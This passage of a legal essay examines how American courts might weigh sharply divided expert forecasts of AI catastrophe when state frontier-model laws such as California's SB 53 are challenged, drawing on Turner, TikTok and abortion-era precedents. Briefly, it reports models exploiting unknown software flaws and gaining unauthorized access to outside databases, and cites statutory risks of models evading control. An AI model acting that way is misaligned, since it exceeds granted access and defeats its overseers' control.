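# Conflicting expert forecasts of AI risk as a basis for legislation

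## Why divided forecasts matter when an AI law is challenged in court

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and training them takes vast amounts of computing power. Many researchers believe that such models could cause disasters, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, mounting a cyberattack on their own, or escaping the control of the people who run them. Several American legislatures have acted on that belief. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.

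These laws rest largely on forecasts, and the forecasters disagree to an extent rare in other fields of regulation. Well-known researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparable, range from below 0.1 percent to well above 10 percent. Courts have a harder time dealing with such a wide range than legislatures, which can decide whom to believe.

Suppose a state requires AI developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe. A developer files a facial challenge, meaning a suit to strike down the law as a whole, and asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case continues. The state submits a sworn declaration from a leading researcher who thinks the danger is grave and near. The developer submits one from a researcher of equal standing who thinks the danger is science fiction. The judge probably has no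 training in machine learning, and at this stage often rules on written filings, without a trial. It can be enough to know which side loses if neither proves its point, so the judge may not have to decide which researcher is right. Under the US Constitution, which side loses in that situation depends on the kind of law.

### When a law about AI is a law about speech

Most business regulation faces few constitutional obstacles, but a law that regulates speech faces more because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge speech. An AI law can regulate speech in several ways.

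AI laws most often regulate speech by compelling disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a government regulates a company's speech when it orders the company to publish information about its products, and they list the California and New York frontier laws among such measures. A law could instead limit publication of the model itself, for example by forbidding a developer to post its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Developers would compare that to a ban on publishing source code, and a federal appeals court treated source code as protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A law could also restrict what a model may tell its users, and a court would then have to decide whether the model's output is speech and, if so, whose. Lawyers still disagree about how far the First Amendment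 protects the publication of models and their output.

Many AI rules avoid the problem. A duty to guard a model's weights against theft, or to pay for the damage a model causes, regulates conduct, and the Supreme Court has long allowed rules on conduct that burden speech only incidentally. A single statute can contain both kinds of provision, and a court may then have to consider them separately and apply different tests.

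### Who loses when the experts split evenly

Judges call the strength of the justification they demand the standard of review, or level of scrutiny. Four standards matter for AI laws.

| Standard | Where it applies | What a court looks for | If the expert evidence splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis review | Ordinary regulation that does not target speech or another fundamental right | Any plausible reason for the law | The challenger loses |
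| *Zauderer* test | Laws that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The state usually wins, unless the split makes the disclosure itself controversial |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Speech rules that do not turn on content; a related test covers commercial speech | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than needed | The state can win if substantial evidence supports the legislature's view |
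| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that turn on the content of speech | A compelling interest, proved, and the least restrictive means | The state loses |

*Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) shows that rational basis review places the whole burden of uncertainty on the challenger. Minnesota had banned throwaway plastic milk containers but still allowed paper cartons, in order to save energy and reduce waste. A trial judge heard the evidence and found that the ban would not achieve this. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway because the point was at least debatable. Under this standard, a company cannot overturn a statute by persuading a judge that the legislators were probably mistaken. One serious researcher's reasoned warning would be enough to uphold an AI law, and a state might need even less.

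Under strict scrutiny the burden shifts to the government, which loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a small religious group wanted to import a sacramental tea that contains an illegal hallucinogen, and a federal statute on religious freedom required the government to meet what amounts to strict scrutiny. Both sides brought experts on whether the tea harmed the people who drank it, and the trial judge found the evidence "in equipoise", or evenly balanced. The government argued that a tie at the preliminary stage should count against the group, because the group was asking for an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that whoever would carry the burden at trial also carries it at the preliminary stage, so the government lost. Five years later, in a case on violent video games, the Court wrote that a state facing strict scrutiny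 "bears the risk of uncertainty".

Intermediate scrutiny leaves a legislature more room to choose among experts. The government still has to justify the law, but under the *Turner Broadcasting* decisions of the 1990s it can rely on a predictive judgment, a forecast of what will happen with or without the law, if substantial evidence supports it. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable legislature could base its conclusion on it, even if other evidence points the other way. The related test for commercial speech, from *Central Hudson* (1980), can be harder to meet. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting business clients in person because the state had produced no study, or even an anecdote, to show that such solicitation led to fraud. Under this test, a state must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce the harm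 "to a material degree".

Disagreement among experts usually bears on whether the state has justified its law. Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, it can also determine which standard the court applies, because this lenient test covers only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the cancer risk. A developer would want to argue, by analogy, that any statement about AI catastrophe is controversial. The state's best reply is probably that its law requires a developer to report what it does. Researchers who disagree about the risk can still agree on whether a company has a written procedure for testing its models. The reply is weaker where a law requires the company to publish its own assessment of the danger, since an assessment is a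 judgment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold think disclosures of judgment are harder to defend than disclosures of fact.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a midyear review by the law firm Alston & Bird, gives the same thresholds for New York. These companies must publish, and follow, a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.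 SB 53 does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model or to meet a set level of safety.

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of these things:

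- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below human extinction. A researcher who finds talk of extinction absurd may still think an AI-run cyberattack is likely to cost a billion dollars one day. A survey limited to extinction would miss that opinion, even though it is the one relevant to the statute.

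New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers of certain advanced models to disclose their safety practices and promptly report serious safety concerns, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by the same date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

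No suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026, though reporters can take a while to notice a complaint. One reason companies may not have sued is that the laws require little that they were not already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that modest measures modeled on industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. The closest thing to a test case is the suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a different California statute, on the disclosure of training data, which has reached a federal appeals court. The federal government could also sue. Alston & Bird note that a December 2025 executive order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. But such a suit might well argue that federal law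 overrides the state's, and then the evidence of danger would hardly come up.

The same scientific dispute has already reached the courts with AI companies as the defendants. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop the development of certain advanced systems. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Plaintiffs in an ordinary civil suit have to prove their case, so an even split among the experts would help the companies.

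Congress may override the state laws before any court rules on them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the three state frontier laws could be among those displaced. On July 23 the two representatives introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day, and as of September LegiScan's bill-tracking page,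 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further step.

Other proposals go further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On November 19, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would add emergency authority to stop dangerous models but leave states free to adopt stronger rules; the bill's text is still to come (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026.

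The federal proposals would put more weight on forecasts than the state laws do. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, explains that under the act, licensed outside organizations would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. Someone would have to decide what counts as adequate, and for how large a risk. An official who blocks a model has to go further and predict harm from a product the public has not yet used.

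### Whether the danger exists, how large it is, and whether the law would help

Expert declarations tend to combine disagreements that a court needs to separate. The first is about whether the danger exists, meaning whether a frontier model could realistically cause the kind of harm the statute describes. Experiments and incidents can help answer that. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, citing models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such incidents provide considerable evidence for the cyberattack part of California's definition, some for the part on evading control, and little for the part on weapons. A database break-in is also much less severe than a billion dollars of damage.

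Probability estimates mostly concern the size of the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent differ by a factor of 40, but both accept that the danger exists. Even the lower figure, multiplied by eight billion people, gives an expected toll of 40 million. Judges have reason to be wary of calling the state's interest compelling on that calculation alone, because if a small probability suffices whenever the stakes are high enough, a state could defend almost any restriction on speech by naming a big enough disaster. The gap between 0.5 and 20 percent therefore matters more for a law that blocks models than for one that requires companies to publish a document, which is a small burden on any view.

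Whether the law would reduce the danger is a separate question, and experts' opinions on it do not always match their opinions on the risk. Some of the people most worried about AI think that moderate laws are too weak. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared, Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a critic could be a better witness for a developer than a skeptic, because the critic concedes the danger but says the law will not help, and under *Edenfield* the state has to prove that it will. A researcher who dismisses extinction may still think that publishing safety tests is sensible and not burdensome.

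This last disagreement takes an unusual form with SB 53, because the law is partly meant to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating information about the risks. If a court accepts that purpose, California has to show only that disclosure would tell officials and the public something they would not otherwise know, not that it prevents catastrophes. Disagreement among experts then supports the state's case. This position is strong under the *Zauderer* test and respectable under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny it looks circular, because the state would be requiring companies to speak in order to find out whether it has a compelling reason to require it.

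## Economic predictions: what Turner Broadcasting decided

The main authority for deferring to a legislature's forecasts is *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a cable television law. Each side had data, economists and a plausible forecast for the industry. Five of the nine justices upheld the law without deciding which forecast was right.

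### What Congress predicted

By 1992 cable reached 60 percent of American households, and the other 40 percent still watched free broadcasts through an antenna. A cable company usually had a monopoly in its area and decided which channels its customers received, including local broadcast stations. Congress thought the companies had good reasons to drop those stations, because the stations competed with them for advertising and many cable companies owned shares in cable networks that could replace them. It therefore passed a "must-carry" law, which made most cable systems set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcasters. Cable companies and programmers sued because the law limited the companies' choice of what to transmit and left less room for other channels.

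Congress predicted that without the law, cable systems would refuse to carry a significant number of local stations. Those stations would then lose viewers, advertising revenue and the money to make programs, until they deteriorated badly or closed. Economists could test both predictions to some extent because the country had recently gone without such a rule, after a federal appeals court struck down earlier versions in 1985 and 1987.

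The case first reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). Five justices held that the law was content-neutral, and so subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it distinguished between channels by how they reached viewers, not by what they showed. But four of the five thought the government had not yet proved its case. It had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them directly and materially. The four saw no evidence that any station had gone bankrupt, given up its license or cut back its broadcasts because cable systems had dropped it. A 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, counted dropped stations but did not show when cable systems dropped the stations or whether they later restored them.

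Justice John Paul Stevens, in a separate opinion in the 1994 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, called the threat at least plausible and would have upheld the law at once. He voted to send the case back only because no outcome would otherwise have had five votes. The other four justices who voted to send it back did not think a plausible prediction and three years of congressional hearings were enough, and wanted evidence on each step of the prediction.

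The lower court spent another 18 months collecting evidence, including expert reports, sworn statements and the cable companies' internal documents. The record grew to tens of thousands of pages. Two of the three judges then ruled for the government without a trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed 5–4 in 1997.

### The figures on each side

| Subject | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
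|---|---|---|
| Carriage on cable | Cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for a year or more, in 7,945 incidents | The average system voluntarily carried the stations that drew about 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable |
| Growth of broadcasting | The growth rate fell from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992 | 263 new stations went on the air, and only 31 went dark, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter |
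| Advertising revenue | Broadcasters' revenue fell 11 percent in real terms from 1986 to 1991, while cable's nearly doubled | Broadcasters' revenue went on growing, though more slowly |

Hardly any of these figures contradict each other. Even the two claims about advertising are compatible if the cable companies did not adjust for inflation. The figure of 1,261 stations is close to the national total of about 1,356 in 1988, but it averages only about six incidents per station in a country with more than 11,000 cable systems, so many of these stations probably lost only a small part of their cable audience. The 263 new stations are no more conclusive as evidence for the other side, because new stations can open whether or not the old ones are healthy.

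The experts disagreed mainly about why broadcasters' revenue had declined and what would happen next. A recession from 1990 to 1992 could explain much of the decline, in which case broadcasters might recover without help. If the cause was cable's growing market power, the decline would continue. The data from before 1992 fit both explanations.

### Why the government won on a divided record

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the main opinion, began by explaining why Congress, rather than a court, should weigh such evidence. Congress is better equipped to gather and evaluate large amounts of data, which matters most when an industry is changing quickly. And a court that replaces Congress's forecast with its own takes over part of the power to make policy, even if its judges know the industry as well as any legislator.

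The cable companies argued that their figures showed broadcasting as a whole would survive without the law. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this "misapprehends the relevant inquiry". A court should ask whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and rested on substantial evidence, not whether it was correct. Kennedy admitted that the record could have supported the opposite conclusion and that the recession might explain the broadcasters' troubles, but he held that Congress was entitled to choose between the explanations.

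Ordinarily, a real dispute about important facts has to go to trial. The government won without one in Turner Broadcasting because even good contrary evidence does not by itself make a legislature's conclusion unreasonable. A judge with two opposing expert declarations about AI might also be able to uphold a law without a trial, provided that the state's evidence was well enough supported.

The cable companies emphasized that few stations had gone bankrupt. Kennedy replied that Congress "is under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs". It could assume that a five-year downward trend would continue, and it could believe the FCC commissioner who had called the existing problems the "tip of the iceberg". Supporters of AI legislation can cite this principle, but the word "entire" matters because part of the harm to broadcasters had already occurred.

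The government also had to show that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and its figures strongly supported this. Broadcasters had gained 5,880 channels out of about 500,000 nationwide, and 94.5 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming. When a law's burden is this small, deferring to a forecast does less harm to the challenger. The companies proposed alternatives, including subsidies for weak stations and switches that would let viewers change between cable and antenna. The Court found each of them inadequate and added that, under intermediate scrutiny, a slightly less restrictive alternative would not have made the law invalid.

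Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote but declined to join the part of the opinion that depended on cable companies acting to suppress competition. He accepted a milder prediction that, without the law, cable systems would carry significantly fewer local stations, those stations would lose revenue, and programs for people without cable would get worse. The Court therefore upheld the law on the prediction that was easier to believe. A state defending an AI law could likewise rest its case on the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack rather than the risk of extinction.

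Breyer's position also affects how much weight different passages carry. Kennedy's remark that courts must defer to Congress on "conflicting economic predictions" is in a section that Breyer joined only in part. The passages on reasonableness and on not having to wait had five votes.

### O'Connor's dissent

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in the 1997 decision in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a group that crossed the usual political lines. She agreed that courts owe deference to Congress's predictive judgments, but wrote that they still have an "independent duty" to identify the government's interests carefully, ask whether Congress's findings are reasonable, and compare the law's goals with its effects. She thought the law favored some programs for their content and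 should have faced strict scrutiny, and that the majority had misapplied even the more lenient test it chose.

O'Connor examined each step of the forecast. She objected that the majority had counted dropped stations without asking how many other stations people in the same area could watch, or whether anyone watched the dropped ones. In 1991, Federal Trade Commission staff had found that most of the dropped stations were distant duplicates of network stations or local stations with few viewers. O'Connor also doubted the motive that Congress attributed to cable companies. Most large companies earned between one and five percent of their revenue from advertising, so dropping a popular station to win advertising would risk their much larger income from subscriptions. Kennedy, however, thought that customers would accept losing a few stations if they gained dozens of cable channels.

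By her figures, two-thirds of the drops in existence in mid-1992, weighted by subscribers affected, were still in place in mid-1994, some 19 months after the law took effect. If the law did not reverse them, they were weak evidence that it was needed.

The majority replied that requiring this kind of detail would improperly burden the legislature, since Congress does not have to build the record an administrative agency would. That is a fair answer to the demand for figures on every local market, but it does not really answer her complaint about circular reasoning. The majority had measured the law's benefit by the number of channels on which stations gained a place, which is what the law ordered, and had then found that the benefit matched the burden.

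O'Connor's objection to old evidence may matter most for AI. The U.S. Supreme Court majority had relied largely on sources about six years older than the act when it rejected the antenna switches. She argued that deference does not extend to judgments about fast-changing technology "based on unquestionably outdated information". Evidence that old would predate ChatGPT. Even if a legislative record was current when a state passed its AI law, it might be badly out of date by the time a court read it. The state could then add newer evidence during the lawsuit, as the government did in *Turner*, where the majority treated such evidence as confirming that Congress had been reasonable.

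### How far the reasoning reaches

The Court's deference in *Turner* depended on the must-carry law being content-neutral. The Court later refused to apply *Turner* to California's restriction on violent video games because that restriction was based on content. A developer who challenges an AI law will therefore probably start by arguing that the law regulates content. If that argument succeeds, much of *Turner* will no longer apply.

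The record was also unusually long, built over three years of hearings and another 18 months of litigation. A state legislature that passes a bill in a single session would struggle to match even the hearings.

The most serious difficulty for AI laws is that the broadcasting forecast extended a harm already under way. Cable systems had dropped stations, some stations had failed, and economists could measure how the loss of viewers reduced revenue. Forecasters of AI-assisted cyberattacks can similarly project from real incidents, but forecasters of human extinction cannot. However, the case for acting early is stronger for extinction, which is irreversible, than for the loss of television stations, which can be replaced. The justices had no reason to discuss irreversible harm in 1997, so *Turner* does not settle whether more severe harm can justify acting on weaker evidence.

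Some scholars doubt that the Court follows a consistent rule here. Lee's *Manipulating Legislative Facts* examines *Turner* and other free speech cases and concludes that deference under intermediate scrutiny varies with many features of the case, such as the medium and how important the speech seems. Norton's *Suspicion, Deference, and the First Amendment* (2025) describes a recurring choice in this area of law between deferring to a government's assertion of danger and distrusting it. A cable company asked the Court to overrule both *Turner* decisions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Cablevision Systems Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2010 and relied on *Turner* again in 2025.

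### TikTok and conduct that has not happened yet

In the later case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Turner* beyond predictions of trends. Congress had ordered that TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users, leave Chinese control or lose the services it needed to operate in the United States. One of its reasons was that China might obtain the users' personal data through TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The challengers argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. They did not seriously dispute what data the app collected or how a foreign government could use it.

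No justice dissented in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Quoting *Turner*, the Court said that legislators often have to forecast events using inferences for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable". Even if China had not yet obtained American TikTok users' data through ByteDance, Congress could reasonably infer that it might, because Chinese law allowed the government to demand the data and China had spent years collecting data on Americans by other means.

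The TikTok ruling helps AI legislation more than *Turner* does. The government had evidence of what China could do and had done elsewhere, but no series of smaller harms on TikTok to project forward. A state could similarly offer tests of what an AI model can do and evidence of incidents involving similar models. The Court also did not ask how probable the harm was. If it is enough that a harm "might" occur, a state may be able to defend its law without defending any particular percentage, and the enormous range of expert estimates would then weaken its case less.

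Several features of *TikTok v. Garland* limit its use. A commentary in the ABA Journal attributes the Court's deference to the national security and foreign policy setting. The opinion cites *Turner* first and then national security as a further reason for respect, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding, which it issued a week after oral argument. It also observed that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk from TikTok's data collection, whereas the evidence on AI is far more divided.

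Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral. He still voted to uphold it because he found the government's interest compelling, although he acknowledged that predicting a foreign adversary's behavior involves "large elements of prophecy". The appeals court had also upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. So a forecast of future conduct can sometimes satisfy even strict scrutiny, at least where the threat comes from a foreign government.

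### Congress and the states

*Turner* and *TikTok* both concerned acts of Congress, while the AI laws now in force come from states. No Supreme Court decision appears to settle whether a state legislature's forecasts deserve the same deference. The 1997 *Turner* opinion can be read either way. Kennedy tied deference to Congress's resources and its authority over "nationwide regulatory policy", but he also wrote more generally that judges may not displace the reasonable conclusion of "a legislative body".

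Later cases give the states some support. In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), on the zoning of adult businesses, four justices cited *Turner* for the view that a city council is better placed than judges to evaluate data on local problems. And the Court refused to apply *Turner* to California's video game law because the standard of review was strict, not because California is a state. But a state can still lose because of its choice of remedy, even if its prediction of harm is not the problem. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a Massachusetts law that kept protesters away from the entrances of abortion clinics failed intermediate scrutiny because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures that had worked elsewhere.

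The local knowledge that helped Los Angeles is a weaker argument for a state AI law, because a model released in one state is available in all of them and the dangers are much the same everywhere. California can reply that several of the largest developers have their headquarters there, but New York would find that harder to argue. A federal statute such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem, and if Congress based it partly on the threat from foreign adversaries, the government could also claim the deference given in *TikTok*.

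## Medical opinion: legislatures and uncertain science from Carhart to Skrmetti

Economists disagreed in *Turner*, and the government won, but the results have been less consistent when doctors have disagreed. In 2000 the Supreme Court treated a split in medical opinion about a surgical procedure as a reason to strike down a law, but in 2007 it treated much the same split as a reason to uphold one. Lawyers on either side of an AI case can therefore quote the Court on how to treat divided expert opinion.

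Most of these cases concern abortion, and the Court has since ended the constitutional right they enforced. Their reasoning about uncertain science still matters, because the Court quoted one of them in a 2025 case about a different medical treatment.

### Jacobson and the choice between medical theories

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. State law set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that vaccination had made him seriously ill as a child. At his trial he offered evidence that vaccination was often useless and sometimes dangerous, but the judge would not admit it.

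The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that some doctors saw little value in vaccination, but he wrote that the legislature, not a court or jury, should decide which way of fighting the disease would work best. Jacobson's evidence could not have helped him, because even if he had shown that some doctors agreed with him, the legislature was free to believe the others.

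Harlan wrote that courts could still strike down a supposed health measure that had no real or substantial relation to health, and he suggested that a person whom vaccination would clearly endanger might be exempt. The case is weaker authority on evenly divided medical opinion than later quotations imply, since most doctors in 1905 favored vaccination. The Court also decided the case long before it developed the modern standards of review.

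### Stenberg and the cost of being wrong

By 2000 about 30 states had banned a method of second-trimester abortion in which the doctor removes the fetus largely intact instead of in parts. Opponents called it partial-birth abortion. Under the undue burden standard set in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a state could not place a substantial obstacle in the path of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. *Casey* also required an exception where an abortion was necessary, "in appropriate medical judgment", to protect the woman's health. Nebraska's ban had no such exception.

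Doctors disagreed about whether the intact method was ever safer than the standard one, and nobody had run controlled studies to find out. The American Medical Association recommended against using the intact method unless the alternatives posed a materially greater risk. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists could not identify a case in which it was the only way to save a woman's life or health, but thought it could sometimes be the most appropriate choice. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four.

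Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion, compared the harm from the two possible mistakes without deciding which doctors were right, in a passage that the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases* reprints. A ban without a health exception would expose some women to needless danger if the doctors who thought the intact method safer were right, while the exception would merely be unnecessary if they were wrong. The disagreement itself meant a "significant likelihood" that those doctors were right, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington record in *American Constitutionalism*. Nebraska therefore lost, even though respected doctors supported its position.

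People who worry about AI often argue that precautions will save lives if the pessimists are right and do little harm if they are wrong. *Stenberg* is an awkward precedent for them, because Breyer used the same form of argument to protect a constitutional right against a law. The argument also works only if the precaution does little harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the health exception would defeat the ban, since a doctor who preferred the intact method could invoke it every time. A developer could similarly object to a law that blocks models, because delaying a model also delays whatever good it would have done.

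### Gonzales: false findings and a valid law

Congress passed its own ban in 2003, again without a health exception. It wrote findings of fact into the statute, including that a "moral, medical, and ethical consensus" regarded the procedure as never medically necessary. Congress also declared that it was not bound by the Nebraska judge's factual findings. If courts had to accept Congress's findings, Congress could in effect reverse *Stenberg* by finding different facts.

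Three federal trial courts heard evidence on the new ban, and all three blocked it. The New York judge found many of the claimed advantages of the intact method "theoretical or false", but he ruled against the government because a significant body of medical opinion supported the method. According to its opinion on Justia, the appeals court agreed with that result because *Stenberg* required a health exception whenever "substantial medical authority" thought a ban could endanger women. The government could therefore lose even if it persuaded a judge that its experts were better.

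The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), with Kennedy now writing for the majority. The government had asked the Court to uphold the ban on the strength of Congress's findings alone. Kennedy refused, writing that courts review such findings deferentially but keep an "independent constitutional duty" to examine them where constitutional rights are at stake. He identified two findings that were wrong. Congress had found that no medical school taught the procedure, but trial witnesses showed that some did. It had also found a medical consensus, which the trial evidence contradicted.

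The doctors who had sued still lost, because Kennedy held that divided medical opinion was enough to save the law. He reasoned that legislatures have "wide discretion" where there is medical and scientific uncertainty, citing *Jacobson* among other cases. He thought that *Stenberg*, as the lower courts read it, left legislatures no margin for error, since some part of the profession will nearly always object to a new restriction. Congress had found that doctors agreed, but the ban survived on the weaker premise that they were divided.

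Legislators writing an AI law could find that a substantial body of researchers considers the danger of catastrophe serious, while others disagree. That finding would be true and hard to attack, whereas a finding that experts agree on the danger would be easy to disprove. The reasoning in *Gonzales* suggests that a finding of disagreement could be sufficient where the standard of review is lenient enough. Kennedy also observed that later events had made some of the findings in the 2003 act outdated, whether or not they were accurate when Congress made them.

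Two features of the case helped the government. The standard method remained legal, and the trial courts had found it safe, so most women did not need the banned one. The suit was also a facial challenge. Kennedy left open a narrower suit on behalf of women with a particular condition, in which a court could measure the medical risk more precisely. He noted that courts are more willing to hear facial challenges under the First Amendment, so a developer with a free speech claim would probably find a facial challenge easier to bring.

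Critics thought the Court had been too generous to Congress. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent cited a trial court's finding that none of the six doctors who testified before Congress had ever performed the procedure. The legal scholar Ronald Turner (2008), in *Gonzales v. Carhart*, quotes Professor Fried's complaint that the Court had previously refused to let Congress overturn constitutional law by "bogus fact finding". The complaint is only partly fair, because Kennedy openly rejected the false findings. But those findings had no consequences for Congress, and a legislature that expects the same treatment has little reason to be careful.

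### Whole Woman's Health and the demand for proven benefits

In 2013 Texas imposed two requirements on abortion providers and defended both as protecting women's health. Doctors who performed abortions had to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, meaning they could admit and treat patients there. Every clinic also had to meet the standards for a surgical center. A federal appeals court upheld nearly all of this, partly because it believed that legislatures, not courts, must resolve medical uncertainty.

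The Supreme Court rejected that view 5–3 in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). Breyer, writing for the majority, quoted the passage in *Gonzales* about the duty to review facts. He added that the Texas statute contained no findings to which a court could defer, so he relied heavily on the trial evidence. He read *Casey* as requiring a court to consider a law's burdens together with its benefits.

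There was little evidence that the Texas law benefited patients. Serious complications occurred in well under 1 percent of abortions. When the justices asked the state's lawyer whether the admitting-privileges rule would have helped even one woman get better treatment, he conceded that the record contained no such case. Childbirth was about 14 times more likely than abortion to be fatal, yet Texas allowed midwives to oversee it in a patient's home.

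The burdens were easier to count. Texas had about 40 clinics before it began enforcing the first requirement and about 20 afterward. The second requirement would have left seven or eight. The number of women of reproductive age living more than 200 miles from a clinic rose from about 10,000 to about 290,000. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the challengers had not proved why each clinic closed.

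A developer challenging an AI law would want the court to use this method, because the state would have to prove a benefit and nobody can count the catastrophes a law has prevented. However, the experts in *Whole Woman's Health* were not really evenly matched. The trial judge had discounted the state's witnesses, partly because a consultant who was not a doctor had been heavily involved in preparing their testimony.

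The method lasted four years, until *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), when the Court struck down Louisiana's nearly identical admitting-privileges law, 5–4. Four justices again weighed benefits against burdens. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had dissented in the Texas case, voted with them only because he thought the Court should follow its recent precedent. He rejected the weighing, reasoning that judges have no common scale for comparing such different things, and repeated the statement in *Gonzales* that legislatures have wide discretion where there is medical and scientific uncertainty.

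*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) then overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey*, ending the constitutional right to abortion on which *Stenberg* and *Whole Woman's Health* depended. Abortion laws now face only rational basis review. The statement about legislatures' wide discretion did not depend on that right, because it came from older public health cases such as *Jacobson*.

### Skrmetti: uncertainty as a reason to act

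A 2023 Tennessee law forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. Doctors may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty. More than 20 states have passed similar laws. The families who challenged Tennessee's law could cite the American Medical Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other major associations, which regard the treatment as medically necessary in appropriate cases.

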